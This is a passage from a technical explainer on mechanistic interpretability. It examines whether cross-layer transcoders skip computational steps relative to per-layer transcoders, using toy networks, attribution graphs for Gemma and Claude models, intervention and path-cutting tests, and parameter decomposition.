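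However, a PLT has less room to go wrong than a CLT. Olah notes that a transcoder has to predict the true result after each nonlinear step, which limits how much its mechanism can differ from the network's. He compares this to requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every operation. A CLT must also match every layer's output, but it can produce layer 10's output from a latent at layer 1, without a separate calculation in the layers between.

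### Penalizing the wrong response to a nudge

Olah proposed penalizing transcoders for responding wrongly to small changes in their input, as a transcoder with a datapoint feature does. The Jacobian of a layer is a table showing how much each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate changes slightly. For the absolute-value layer at p, raising one of the first three coordinates changes only the matching output, but for the transcoder with the datapoint feature, it changes all three.

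Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between the two tables to the training loss. The full tables would be expensive to compute, so Olah picks a random direction v, works out how the layer and the transcoder would each respond to a small step along it, and penalizes the difference:

‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

Averaged over random directions, this equals the full penalty up to a constant. In the toy model, the datapoint feature disappeared, but the latents for the three coordinates remained slightly rotated.

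A transcoder could artificially change its Jacobian, with little loss of sparsity, by learning latents that have large weights but are barely active. Olah found that a tanh penalty helps to prevent this. He also argues that the transcoder's Jacobian should not match the network's perfectly if the network has superposition. If one feature is spread over ten neurons that also help to represent other features, the network's Jacobian contains one large component for that feature and nine small ones for the rest. A transcoder with a single latent for the feature should reproduce only the large component.

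The same idea might stop a CLT from skipping steps. On the four true inputs of the XOR network, i changes one for one with each of e, f, g and h. A CLT with no active latents in layer 1 does not respond to those values at that layer, so the penalty would be large. Olah tested the idea on a single layer, not on a CLT.

Lange and colleagues suggest another similar loss that would reward latents whose activations correlate with those of the neurons at their layer. They also considered penalizing a CLT for having many more active latents in its early layers than in its late ones, but this could force it to learn spurious latents for a layer that does little.

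### Summed lengths and shorter reach

Lange and colleagues think the most promising near-term experiment is to change how the penalty measures decoder length. It would use the sum of the lengths at each layer, as in the crosscoder loss, instead of the joined length. A latent that writes to ten layers with length 1 at each would then have a total length of 10 instead of 3.16, the same as ten separate latents. They had not trained a CLT this way when they proposed the change.

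Another researcher had tried summing the decoder lengths in CLTs for Alibaba's Qwen 3 models and reported in the online discussion that it made little difference to how the active latents were spread over the layers. It also produced a wider range of decoder lengths, which made it harder to choose the constant inside the tanh. He suggested that an additional penalty on the decoder lengths might help.

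This is one informal report, and it measured the spread of active latents, not whether the CLT skipped steps. The penalty table suggests why the change might do so little. When c is 1, the tanh has already levelled off at a length of 3.16, so increasing the length to 10 raises the penalty only from 0.996 to 1.000, while ten separate latents have a total penalty of 7.62. Summing the lengths removes most of the shared latent's advantage when c is 0.1 and all of it when there is no tanh. A fair test would therefore also have to change the tanh, which Ameisen and colleagues chose partly because it gave a slightly better trade-off between error and sparsity.

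A more drastic option is to limit how many layers a latent can write to. If each latent could reach only five layers, a CLT for an 80-layer model would need about 400 decoder matrices instead of 3,240, so training it would take much less compute. A latent could no longer jump from layer 1 to layer 60. Lange and colleagues expect this to prevent the worst cases, although a latent could still skip steps within its five layers, and several latents could each skip a few steps in turn.

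Narrowing the window prevents the shortcut in the XOR network only if the window covers a single layer, because the shortcut goes from layer 0 to layer 1. A cross-layer transcoder with a one-layer window is a set of per-layer transcoders.

A shorter window also loses some of the benefit of merging copies. Lindsey and colleagues found no window width that captured most of that benefit for crosscoders, though they did not measure faithfulness.

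### A single sparsity budget for all layers

TopK methods fix the number of active latents instead of penalizing them. For Qwen3-8B, Zhuo and colleagues compared their pooled budget of 360 active latents per token across all 36 layers with a version that keeps exactly ten at every layer.

The aim was better reconstruction. With ten latents at every layer, the unexplained variance was between 5% and 12% in the first few layers and above 40% in layers 15 to 19. Between layers 5 and 27, the number of latents a layer received in the pooled version correlated at 0.85 with its unexplained variance under the fixed budget of ten.

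The pooled version did better in the first 27 layers and worse in the last nine, with the largest loss, 2.2 points, at layer 35. The replacement score rose from 0.58 to 0.62, but a dictionary can also raise this score by skipping steps.

A pooled budget could also be shared across tokens, so that difficult tokens get more latents. Zhuo and colleagues tried this with one budget for a whole batch. In training, this version left 27.0% of the variance unexplained, about the same as the version with a fixed budget per token. But on new text it needs a fixed threshold for each latent, and those thresholds came out too high. Only 289 latents were active on average, and the unexplained variance rose to 29.0%.

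Fixing the number of active latents per token also let the researchers skip the calculations for inactive latents, which made each training step 2.9 times as fast. They could also vary the size of the dictionary without changing the number of active latents. Doubling the dictionary size reduced the unexplained variance by about 11%, and doubling the number of active latents reduced it by about 9%.

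None of this removes the incentive to skip steps, and parts of the method may strengthen it. A TopK loss has no penalty on decoder vectors, so it removes even the small penalty for writing to more layers. The pooled version's ranking rule also favours early latents, because it multiplies each latent's activation by the length of its decoder vectors joined together. A first-layer latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of 36 layers has a joined length of √36 = 6, so it scores six times as high as a last-layer latent that has the same activation and writes one vector of length 1.

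The results show some sign of this. Layer 3 received 13.8 latents per token, almost as many as the hardest layers, even though it was easy to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the high count to the small penalty for writing to later layers, and cite Lange and colleagues for the explanation. The last layers received few latents of their own, which could mean that the early latents skip later steps, or that the later MLPs mostly amplify what is already there.

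The fixed budget per layer prevents this imbalance, since no layer can end up without latents, but it can force a layer to activate latents it doesn't need. A small budget also favors lookup tables. On the true inputs of the XOR network, a faithful copy needs two latents at layer 0 and one at layer 1. With a budget of one latent per layer, the copy cannot reconstruct those inputs, but a table with one latent per input can.

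## Do cross-layer dictionaries skip steps in real language models?

The XOR network shows that a CLT can skip a step. The true steps of a language model are unknown, so researchers rely on indirect evidence. They compare a CLT with per-layer transcoders (PLTs) for the same model, or intervene on the model's internals and check whether it responds as the CLT predicts. The comparisons give real reason to suspect that CLTs skip steps in language models too. The interventions are more reassuring, at least over a few layers, but most of them could not have detected a skipped step.

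### A crowded first layer

If training favours early latents that write to many layers, a CLT should have more active latents in early layers than in late ones. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small. They trained a CLT on 100 million tokens of web text, with about 10,000 latents per layer and an average of 12 to 15 active per layer. They trained PLTs the same way, summing the loss over all layers, so the PLTs could also use more latents where the activations were harder to describe.

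In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, and the late layers were especially sparse. The PLTs had a similar number at every layer, so the unevenness comes from the cross-layer design and not from something peculiar to GPT-2's first layer.

But a CLT that merged copies perfectly would also have an uneven number of active latents across layers. Suppose layer 0 writes 13 features, and every later MLP strengthens ten of these and writes three new ones. PLTs need 13 active latents at each layer, while a CLT needs 13 at layer 0 and only three at each later layer. The CLT then has more than four times as many active latents at layer 0 as at any later layer, without skipping any computation. Lange and colleagues treat a lopsided count as the most direct warning sign of skipped computation, but it can equally be a sign that the CLT is merging copies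 as intended.

### Nearly all the credit goes to two layers

Lange and colleagues also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using an open CLT by Hanna and Piotrowski and the PLTs from Gemma Scope. A third of the prompts were memorized passages, such as software licences, a third were written by hand, and a third were sentences from news sites, Wikipedia and similar sources. They report 60 prompts in the text but 45 in the plot caption.

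For each prompt, they took the positive connections in the graph for the model's most likely next token and calculated what share came from latents in layers 0 to n. With the PLTs, this share rose roughly in a straight line as n increased, so every layer contributed about equally. With the CLT, it jumped at layer 1, and latents in layers 0 and 1 supplied nearly all of it.

Much of this gap comes from how the two dictionaries assign credit. A connection from a CLT latent adds up what the latent writes at every layer before the target. If ten MLPs each add 1 to the score of the right token, a PLT graph credits each layer with 10%. If one latent at layer 0 predicts all ten contributions, a CLT graph credits layer 0 with 100%. Both graphs describe the same ten MLPs, and the CLT graph looks the same whether those MLPs amplify an early feature or carry out ten different steps.

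It is more surprising that latents in the first two layers can predict so much of what later MLPs write. Only two attention layers can bring in information from other tokens before the layer 1 MLP runs. Later attention layers may do some of the remaining computation, because early latents at previous tokens can affect the output through attention heads. Both kinds of graph hold attention patterns fixed, so they show what information a head moved but not why it attended to a particular token.

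This omission can hide the main step of a computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Replacing the CLT with PLTs would not have fixed this, so the omission cannot explain the whole gap on Gemma. Differences in training might explain some of the gap, since the two Gemma dictionaries came from separate projects and Lange and colleagues did not match them as they had on GPT-2.

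In another study of Gemma 2 2B, Palit and colleagues tracked a toxicity score that rises most steeply at layer 22, but two CLT latents at layer 0 carry most of the signal that predicts it. One fires on insults about a person's intelligence and the other on expletives and slurs. The MLPs near layer 22 may only strengthen a signal already clear from the words themselves, or they may do further work that the CLT assigns to layer 0.

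Some concepts started later. Two of the three main latents for truthfulness were at layer 9, and a latent that marked questions requiring a comparison was at layer 11. A CLT for this model can therefore have useful latents in its middle layers, at least when the graph explains a concept score instead of the next token.

### One word of the MIT licence

The most detailed evidence concerns how Gemma 2 2B predicts the word "sell" in the MIT licence, a short legal text that accompanies much free software. The licence's list of what users may do with the software includes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B has memorized this passage and predicts "sell" with nearly 100% probability. Lange and colleagues investigated whether it only recites the stored text or also uses its general knowledge of language.

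The PLT graph contains two groups of late latents at the word "or". One group promotes words related to selling, such as "sell", "sold", "selling" and "sale". The other fires on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs, such as "edit", "build" and "bake". The only word that both groups promote strongly is "sell". For example, if each group adds 3 to the logits of the words it promotes, "sell" gains 6 and the others gain 3. A lead of 3 in logits makes a word about 20 times as probable as each of the others.

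To test whether the verb latents were specific to the licence, the researchers had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 controls without them. The latents fired at the expected position in 11 of the 20 prompts and in none of the controls. Steering the latents with a strength of −0.7 made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell".

They then made up a licence that also contained a list of present-tense verbs. The same latents were active, and the same kind of steering moved the model's predictions from the present tense to forms such as "publishing", "printing" and "licensing".

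The researchers found no counterpart to the verb latents in the CLT's graph. They accept that a CLT could reasonably merge an intermediate feature into an earlier latent for the memorized licence if the feature occurred only in memorized text. But the verb latents also fire on ordinary lists of verbs, so merging them would omit a general step that the network seems to use.

The two graphs suggest opposite explanations of the same prediction. In the PLT graph, the verb latents take input from the verbs in the list and latents for software and legal text. The selling latents depend on more abstract latents for the "and/or" construction and the software licence context. Some tokens of the licence also connect directly to the selling latents, which may reflect memorization. In this explanation, the general circuits are always active and a few memorized entries correct their result.

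The CLT graph also has a latent for words related to selling, and another that fires at exactly the commas in this list of verbs. But these connect mainly to latents in layers 0 and 1, which either respond to particular tokens or fire regardless of the text. According to this graph, the model looks up the next word from the tokens without using its general knowledge of verbs.

### What the licence case can establish

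The steering result gives only limited support to the PLT account. The verb latents are at layer 22 and layer 25, the network's last layer, and they directly promote present-tense verbs, so steering them negatively should lower the scores of those verbs almost automatically. The result confirms what the latents write, but not that the network computed that output from the list of verbs through the steps in the PLT graph. The activation test only partly supports the label "list of present-tense verbs", since nine of the 20 lists did not activate the latents.

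The missing CLT latent also has several possible explanations. The CLT might have spread present-tense verbs over many narrow latents, none of which would look like the general one. Similarly, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them, and the latents became narrower as the CLT grew. The CLT could also have left this part of the MLP outputs in its reconstruction error.

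The frequency of the MIT licence in public code favours Lange and colleagues, because Olah's note in the Transformer Circuits Thread showed that a transcoder can learn a latent for a repeated input even when the layer treats that input like any other. A latent that fires at exactly the commas of the licence's list looks like an example. But PLTs can make the same error, so we cannot treat their graph as the correct answer.

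Lange and colleagues concede that Gemma may really use a shallow lookup table here, with the CLT representing it faithfully and the intermediate structure being an artifact of the PLTs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, the version of the work listed for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, calls the evidence from language models "preliminary".

In the online discussion of the work, one reader found the attribution curves compelling but thought the licence case showed only that one CLT had missed one latent. Lange answered that this was the point, because the training loss encourages CLTs to miss such latents, and that more case studies were on the way. He also said that CLTs fail on memorized sequences, which his group could not yet explain. If CLTs tend to become lookup tables, they should handle memorized text best. If the CLT reconstructs the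 licence badly, its graph may be poor evidence for either account.

### Does the model respond as the graph predicts?

Intervening on the model avoids having to choose one dictionary as the reference. Ameisen and colleagues took the CLT graphs for 20 prompts, turned off each latent individually, and recorded how much the activations of later latents changed. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the influence that the graph assigned to each pair of latents was 0.72, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and unrelated rankings give about 0. Few pairs had a large influence in the graph but no effect in the model, or the reverse.

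They also measured how much turning off each latent changed the model's predictions. A latent's total influence in the graph predicted this change better than its direct connection to the output did, and both did better than its activation.

Part of this agreement is guaranteed. A connection in the graph is the product of what one latent writes and what another reads, with attention held fixed. The experiment removes the same written vectors, also with attention fixed, so if the intervention covers all the layers between the two latents, the second must respond as the graph predicts. The informative cases are indirect, where latent A excites B and B excites C. As Ameisen and colleagues point out, turning off A automatically reduces B, so the test is whether C falls too.

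The correlation also covers only latents that exist, so a step that the CLT has skipped contributes no pair to the comparison. The trained CLT for the XOR network had no active latents in its second layer, so the output would have been the only thing downstream to measure.

Merged latents also complicate the researchers' interventions, which changed what each latent wrote only at its own layer and the next two, and then let the network run. Suppose a latent writes 1 at each of layers 1 to 6, so that the graph gives it an influence of 6 on a target latent at layer 7. Turning it off at layers 1 to 3 directly removes 3. If layers 4 to 6 compute their shares from the original evidence, they still write 3, and the target loses only half of the 6. If they depend on what layers 1 to 3 wrote, they write nothing, and the target loses all 6.

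The larger effect matches the graph's prediction better, but it would occur whether layers 4 to 6 amplified the feature or carried out separate steps that the latent had skipped. The smaller effect would occur if the layers computed the feature jointly, the case CLTs were designed for. A high correlation is therefore good evidence that the graph ranks the latents' effects on each other roughly correctly, but poor evidence that each latent stands for a single step.

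### Agreement that fades with distance

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the replacement as a whole. They perturbed the residual stream at one token identically in the original 18-layer model and in the local replacement model, which adds back the CLT's errors and fixes the attention patterns. Some perturbations were random directions, some were the encoder vectors of latents, and some came from changing an earlier latent. At each later layer, they compared how the two models' activations had changed from their unperturbed values.

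One layer after the push, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. At a cosine of 0.8, this error is at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the replacement model also got the size of the change about right. If the comparison used the residual stream itself, some of the agreement comes from the original push, which is still present in both models.

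The agreement declined over further layers. The direction of the change drifted gradually, but its size could become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect that fixed normalization causes the size errors. In the real model, rescaling dampens a growing disturbance, but the local replacement model keeps the scale from the undisturbed run. They conclude that the replacement predicts effects reasonably well a few layers later but much worse many layers later.

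PLTs had broadly similar cosine similarities in the same test. One layer after the push, their squared error was lower than the CLT's, but in the largest PLTs it grew slightly faster over several layers. The researchers suggest that the CLT benefits from its shorter paths.

This is probably the best evidence against widespread step-skipping in CLTs. A CLT that skips steps fails to respond when someone disturbs the middle of the network, as in the XOR example. If this were common, CLTs should do clearly worse than PLTs after a disturbance, and on the whole they did not. However, both dictionaries were poor approximations after many layers, and an average over many disturbances could hide serious failures in particular circuits.

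The largest CLTs also appeared slightly less faithful than smaller ones. One would expect this if the additional latents served as entries in a lookup table, although Ameisen and colleagues don't make that connection.

### Steering a latent that writes to many layers

Turning a latent up or down is simple when it writes to one layer, but harder for a CLT latent, because some of the vectors it writes may cause others. Suppose layer 2 writes a feature at strength 1, and the MLPs of layers 3 and 4 each add half of the strength already present. They add 0.5 and 0.75, bringing the total to 2.25. A CLT latent at layer 2 learns to write 1, 0.5 and 0.75 at the three layers.

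Suppose a researcher adds these three vectors to the stream on a prompt where the feature is absent. Layer 3's MLP reads 1 and writes 0.5, and the researcher adds another 0.5, bringing the total to 2. Layer 4's MLP then writes 1, and the researcher adds 0.75. The total is 3.75 instead of 2.25, because the added vectors already include the amplification that the MLPs perform again.

To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues use constrained patching. They calculate the changed MLP outputs in advance, hold the MLPs to those values over a chosen range of layers, and let the later layers run freely. This gives the correct total in the example, but the MLPs inside the range cannot respond to changes in their inputs, so the experiment cannot reveal steps that happen there.

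The result therefore depends on where the range ends. In one example, the 18-layer model had to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The latents for "Analytics" act mainly through latents at layer 13 and beyond that promote acronyms containing an A. Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off before the range reached layer 13 and then shrink as the range extended further, because the layers with the acronym latents would then be held fixed too.

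In their case studies, they usually tried several ranges and used the one with the largest effect. Choosing the range this way makes it easier to confirm a proposed mechanism. They also often had to push latents to negative multiples of their normal activation, since setting them to zero changed the output too little. Iterative patching instead recalculates the latents inside the range, but its errors build up from layer to layer.

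These choices make a failed experiment hard to interpret. If steering a merged latent has little effect, the latent may be wrong, or the range may have left out the layers where it matters. Lange and colleagues had hoped that CLTs would make steering easier, because each feature would have one latent instead of many copies, but they often found it harder. They consider this consistent with unfaithful circuits, but not proof of them.

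### Comparisons by other groups

In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published a survey of circuit-tracing work on the website Neuronpedia. The survey compares CLTs and PLTs on GPT-2 small, using the same 260 prompts for each dictionary. To give both about the same number of parameters, the researchers used 32,768 latents per layer for the CLTs and 131,072 for the PLTs. A 12-layer CLT has 90 weight matrices and a set of PLTs has 24, so they have about 2.9 and 3.1 million latent vectors respectively.

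The CLTs generally reached higher replacement scores at the same sparsity and also did better on Llama 3.2 1B, though the researchers describe the PLTs as "not dramatically worse". These results make it less likely that the CLTs' advantage in earlier work came only from having more parameters. They are weak evidence about whether CLTs skip steps, because skipping a step can also raise the replacement score.

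The survey provides some evidence about where the CLTs' advantage comes from. If later MLPs mostly passed features along by a linear transformation, PLTs with a linear skip connection should capture most of the benefit. On GPT-2, they did not do significantly better than ordinary PLTs, and on Llama they did somewhat better but still not as well as CLTs. This counts against the simplest benign explanation, that cross-layer connections only carry features forward. However, the researchers suspect that skip connections also carry errors forward, which could cancel their benefit. They list what the cross-layer connections correspond to in the network as an open question.

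The survey also shows that matching a model's output is a separate goal from getting a good graph. The researchers fine-tuned skip PLTs to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to GPT-2's. KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between the two sets of predictions, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

Chatzoudis and colleagues likewise found that an image model had almost the same accuracy with either dictionary. They continued with the CLT because only its decoders show explicitly how each layer contributes to later ones. That is a good reason to prefer a CLT for studying connections between layers, but it doesn't establish whether the network itself has those connections.

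### Steps that remain in the graphs

Some computations still take more than one step in a CLT. Ameisen and colleagues used a CLT to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. In one path, latents for the last digits, 6 and 9, activate a latent for that pair of digits, which activates latents for sums ending in 5. These combine with a separate path for the approximate size of the answer to produce 95.

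When the researchers suppressed the latents for the final 6, the later latents on the digit path also weakened, while the path for the approximate size stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98. The experiment does not guarantee indirect effects like this.

The intermediate latents are there partly because a single latent can only apply a threshold to a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose a latent adds a number for the first digit to a number for the second. Its weighted sums for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 then add up to the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, since both pairs use the same first digits and the same second digits. If it fires on both problems that equal 5, it must also fire on at least one that does not. So no single latent that reads the digits this way can detect "sum equals 5".

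The limit prevents a general shortcut but not a lookup table. A table of 100 latents could cover every pair of final digits, with each latent writing its answer directly to the output. The CLT used latents for pairs of digits, but it also kept the later latents for their sums. So a CLT can preserve a chain of steps even where a lookup table would be fairly small.

The network may not follow this chain. Kantamneni and colleagues found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs of the same task show tables of digit combinations. In their survey, Lindsey and colleagues attribute this difference to the training objective, which rewards transcoders for preserving information but not its geometry. The problem affects both PLTs and CLTs.

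The survey also describes a graph for Gemma 2 2B on the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Latents for Texas activate first, followed by latents that promote "Austin", but other paths go directly from Dallas to Austin. The tool that made the graph supported PLTs before it added CLTs, so this may well be a PLT graph. Either way, a direct path is not necessarily an artifact of the CLT, because a network can learn both a two-step route and a shortcut for the same question.

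The company Goodfire compared a CLT graph with an earlier account by Hanna and colleagues of a circuit in GPT-2. The prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should continue with a number above 11. Some latents promoted large numbers whatever the starting year. Others fired only when the year ended in a number close to 11, and one promoted even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with the task. The earlier account had not described such narrow rules. Goodfire's researchers think the narrowness probably comes from how sparse transcoders learn to represent a computation, and that comparing graphs for many years could reveal a more general circuit.

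## What test can separate one shared computation from a chain of steps?

Two networks can have identical activations on every input but compute them differently. Suppose layer 1 in both networks reads some evidence of strength e and writes e along a feature's direction u. In network A, layer 2 also reads the evidence and writes e along u, which is cross-layer superposition. In network B, layer 2 reads the strength along u and adds the same amount, which is amplification. In both networks, the strength along u is e after layer 1 and 2e after layer 2.

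A dictionary trained on these activations would have the same reconstruction error, sparsity and decoder norms for both networks. Good scores also can't rule out a chain of different steps, as the XOR network showed. To learn how two layers depend on each other, researchers must examine what the later layer reads, or change its input and see what it writes.

### Do the layers write in the same direction?

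Lange and colleagues suggest comparing the directions in which the two layers write. They argue that if the earlier layer's direction is largely orthogonal to the later layer's output, the earlier layer is computing an intermediate feature that the later layer transforms, not just maintaining the same feature. They call this unambiguous evidence of a multi-step circuit.

This comparison gives the right answer in the XOR network. Each value has its own direction in the stream, so the four intermediate values are exactly perpendicular to the final output. Under amplification, both layers write along u and the cosine is 1. The cosine is also 1 in the simplest form of cross-layer superposition, so the comparison can't distinguish networks A and B. Under persistence, the later layer writes nothing along u, so there is nothing to compare.

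Perpendicular outputs are weaker evidence of a multi-step circuit than Lange and colleagues suggest, because comparing outputs ignores what the later layer reads. If layer 5 writes a feature for French text and layer 6 writes one for legal text, their outputs may be perpendicular although neither layer needs the other. In the ten-layer network of ANDs, every neuron writes to its own output dimension, so all ten layers' outputs are perpendicular. But no layer reads what another wrote, and the layers compute each AND jointly. The comparison would therefore misclassify a clear case of cross-layer superposition as a multi-step circuit.

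Checking for parallel outputs can also make a chain of steps look like one shared computation. If layer 2 of the toy network that computes xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) corrected a mistake in layer 1's output, that would be a second step, but the two layers' outputs could still be parallel.

Lindsey and colleagues found that many crosscoder latents change direction across an MLP, but this finding is ambiguous for the same reason. Direction becomes informative once a researcher knows that the later layer depends on the earlier one.

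### Cutting one path and leaving both outputs in place

Lange and colleagues think the cleanest way to separate the two cases is to remove the earlier layer's contribution from the later layer's input but leave it in the rest of the network. With two layers, we record what layer 1 writes, subtract it from layer 2's input only, and add layer 2's new output to the stream, which still contains layer 1's output. If the stream ends up the same as in the normal run, the layers were already parallel on that input.

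The table compares this cut with deleting layer 1's output everywhere. The evidence e is 1 in each row. In the multi-step circuit, layer 1 writes a different feature v at strength 1, and layer 2 writes 2v along u. The numbers are the final strength along u:

| Explanation | Normal run | Layer 1's output deleted everywhere | Only the path to layer 2 cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1 | 0 | 1 |
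| Amplification | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Cross-layer superposition | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Multi-step circuit | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting the output everywhere gives zero in three of the four cases, so it can't separate those three. Cutting the path leaves the strength unchanged under both persistence and cross-layer superposition, but layer 2 writes along u in the normal run only under cross-layer superposition. Under both amplification and a multi-step circuit, cutting the path stops layer 2 from writing along u. These two can be separated by checking for the feature along u before layer 2 runs, since an amplified feature is already present there.

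Lange and colleagues predict that the model's behaviour should survive the cut under cross-layer superposition and fail in a multi-step circuit. For an amplified feature, the result would depend on how much of it later layers need. Cutting the path switches off a later neuron that fires only when the strength along u exceeds 1.5, but has no visible effect if the neuron's threshold is 0.5. Measuring what layer 2 writes is therefore a better test than checking whether the model still gives the right answer.

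Lange and colleagues made this argument for the XOR network, whose four intermediate values are easy to remove because they lie in separate directions. The network fails without them, so its layers form a chain of steps.

Two studies have made similar cuts in language models, one for the six erasing heads in GELU-4L and the other, by Kim and Lim, for whole neighbouring layers. Neither tested whether several layers compute one feature jointly.

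Testing a single feature is harder. Subtracting all of layer 1's output would remove unrelated features too, so a researcher must subtract only the part along the feature's direction. That direction usually comes from a dictionary. If the direction is wrong, layer 2's output may hardly change, and the layers will look parallel even if they are not.

Normalization also interferes with the test, because layer 2 reads a rescaled copy of the stream. If the stream has length 100 and layer 1 supplied a part of length 30 perpendicular to the rest, removing that part shortens the stream to about 95.4, so layer 2 reads everything else about 5% too strongly. Keeping the scale from the normal run avoids this.

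Layers that are further apart have more paths between them to cut. The output of layer 5's MLP can reach layer 8's MLP directly, through layer 6's MLP, through layer 7's MLP, or through both. Cutting the direct path leaves the other three, and attention adds more paths.

A neuron that needs both the evidence e and the earlier layer's output u, such as ReLU(e + u − 1), can look like an amplifier in this test. Removing e instead would distinguish them, because a pure amplifier would still produce output.

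### When later layers repair the damage

Self-repair, which McGrath and colleagues called the hydra effect in 2023, can make a chain of steps look like parallel computation.

We can add a third layer to the multi-step circuit from the table, with a neuron that computes ReLU(2e − u) and writes the result along u. In the normal run, e is 1 and u is 2, so this neuron writes nothing. If we cut the path from layer 1 to layer 2, layer 2 writes nothing along u and the third layer adds 2, so the final strength is still 2. A researcher who looked only at the end of the network would wrongly conclude that layer 2 did not need layer 1.

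To avoid this mistake, researchers can measure what layer 2 writes before layer 3 runs. They can also hold layer 3 at its normal output, which is zero here, so that the loss remains visible.

Layer 2 may compensate when layer 1's output is missing. Suppose layer 1 writes 1 along u and layer 2 adds whatever is needed to bring the total to 2. If we delete layer 1's output everywhere, layer 2 writes 2 and the total stays at 2, so layer 1 seems to do nothing. If we cut only the path from layer 1 to layer 2, layer 1's contribution remains, layer 2 writes 2, and the total rises to 3. The path cut therefore shows that layer 2 depends on layer 1, which the full deletion hides. We have to measure the feature's strength to see this, because the feature is present in both cases.

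### Half-built features in the errors of a dictionary?

If several layers build a feature together, the residual stream partway through those layers contains only some of their contributions. An SAE trained at that depth may have no latent for the unfinished feature, leaving it in the reconstruction error. A small research team looked for such features in Gemma 2 2B in a project that ended in 2025.

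They studied how the model chooses the verb form after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the subject "girls" takes "go", not "goes". Using a method by Marks and colleagues, they built a graph of this computation with Gemma Scope's SAE latents and errors as its nodes. They scored performance by how strongly the model favored the correct verb form, on a scale where 1 is the intact model and 0 is the model with every node held at its average value.

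This scale is unstable when the model has no clear preference, because the two reference values are then close together. The team therefore kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model was confident. On these prompts, a circuit of about 1,000 nodes scored 0.53 on average, down from 0.83 on the full set. The circuit worked well on about half the prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

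At the last word of the clause ("hate"), the errors in successive layers mainly influenced one another. The layer 17 error strongly influenced a layer 18 latent for plural subjects. From layer 18 onwards, the errors mattered much less. The team suspected that the earlier errors were unfinished versions of that latent's feature.

To test this, they replaced the errors at that word with their average values in every layer except the last two, which reduced the score to 0.13. They then set selected latents back to the values they had in the undamaged model:

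| Latents restored | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| The plural-subject latent at layer 18 | no improvement |
| The 25 most important at layer 18 | about 0.6 |
| The 25 most important at layers 18 and 19 | roughly 0.75 to 0.9 |
| As few as three from layers 16 to 21 | about 1 |

The team had expected the single latent to be enough, but this simplest version of their idea failed. They now suggest that a group of latents at layers 18 and 19 represents features that several layers compute jointly, and that the errors contain the intermediate results. Removing errors in a sliding window of four layers did the most damage at layers 14 to 17 and very little from layer 18 onwards. The team acknowledges that the effect in late layers might be small because later components compensate.

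The restoration experiment can't distinguish joint computation from the other explanations, because it supplies the finished result regardless of how the model computed it. If we deleted the four intermediate values in the XOR network and then set the final output to its correct value, the network would also give the right answer. The experiment does suggest that most of what the errors contribute to this task passes through a fairly small group of later latents. The last layer's error is an exception, since restoring latents from other layers never made up for losing it.

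The errors may contain complete features for which the SAEs have no latent. Layer 15 might write an intermediate feature that layer 18 turns into the plural-subject feature, which would be a multi-step circuit. The team finds it odd that about 12 SAEs in a row would miss a feature needed for such common grammar. But if one layer wrote a feature that sparse dictionaries represent poorly, and it persisted unchanged, the SAEs at later layers could easily miss it too.

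In the circuit that Marks and colleagues published, attention brings information about the subject to this word only at layer 16. If that is right, the errors at layers 14 and 15 are unlikely to contain a half-built feature for whether the subject is plural. They may instead contain information that attention heads use to find the subject.

The team also considered whether the errors are leftovers of older, cruder mechanisms that training never removed, but they think the damage was too great for a side mechanism. One researcher used linear classifiers to test another idea, that the errors contain many Boolean combinations of simpler features. Classifiers trained on the errors at first did better than those trained on the full stream, but the advantage disappeared with a better training method.

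They planned to follow up with a crosscoder over the critical layers and check whether its decoder norms rose along with the importance of the errors, but too many of its latents never fired and its reconstructions were poor. Even a successful crosscoder would not have settled the question, because amplification also produces gradually rising norms. Cutting the paths among the MLPs of layers 14 to 17 would be more informative, because layers that compute a feature jointly should keep writing their shares after the cut.

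### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Networks A and B have the same activations but different weights, because layer 2 reads e in one and u in the other. Parameter decomposition works on the weights, splitting them into parts. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes the reasoning: if training writes mechanisms directly into the weights, it is natural to look for them there.

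*Interpretability in Parameter Space* uses attribution-based parameter decomposition to split a network's weights into components. Each component has a value for every weight, so one component can span several layers. The components must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed on any input, and each should be simple, meaning that it spans few directions and layers. In principle, a single component could represent a fact such as "The sky is blue" even if the neurons that store it are in different layers.

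The method recovered most of the functions that the two-layer toy network spreads over both layers. It began with 200 components so that 100 could drop out. More of the remaining components represented two functions at once than in the one-layer version, partly because the method activates a fixed number of components per batch of inputs.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* replaces these large components with subcomponents that each belong to one weight matrix. A small trained function predicts how much the network needs each subcomponent on a given input, with a causal importance g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number m and requires the network's output to stay the same:

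m = g + (1 − g)r

Here r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with g = 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. A penalty on g pushes the method to minimize the number of subcomponents it marks as needed.

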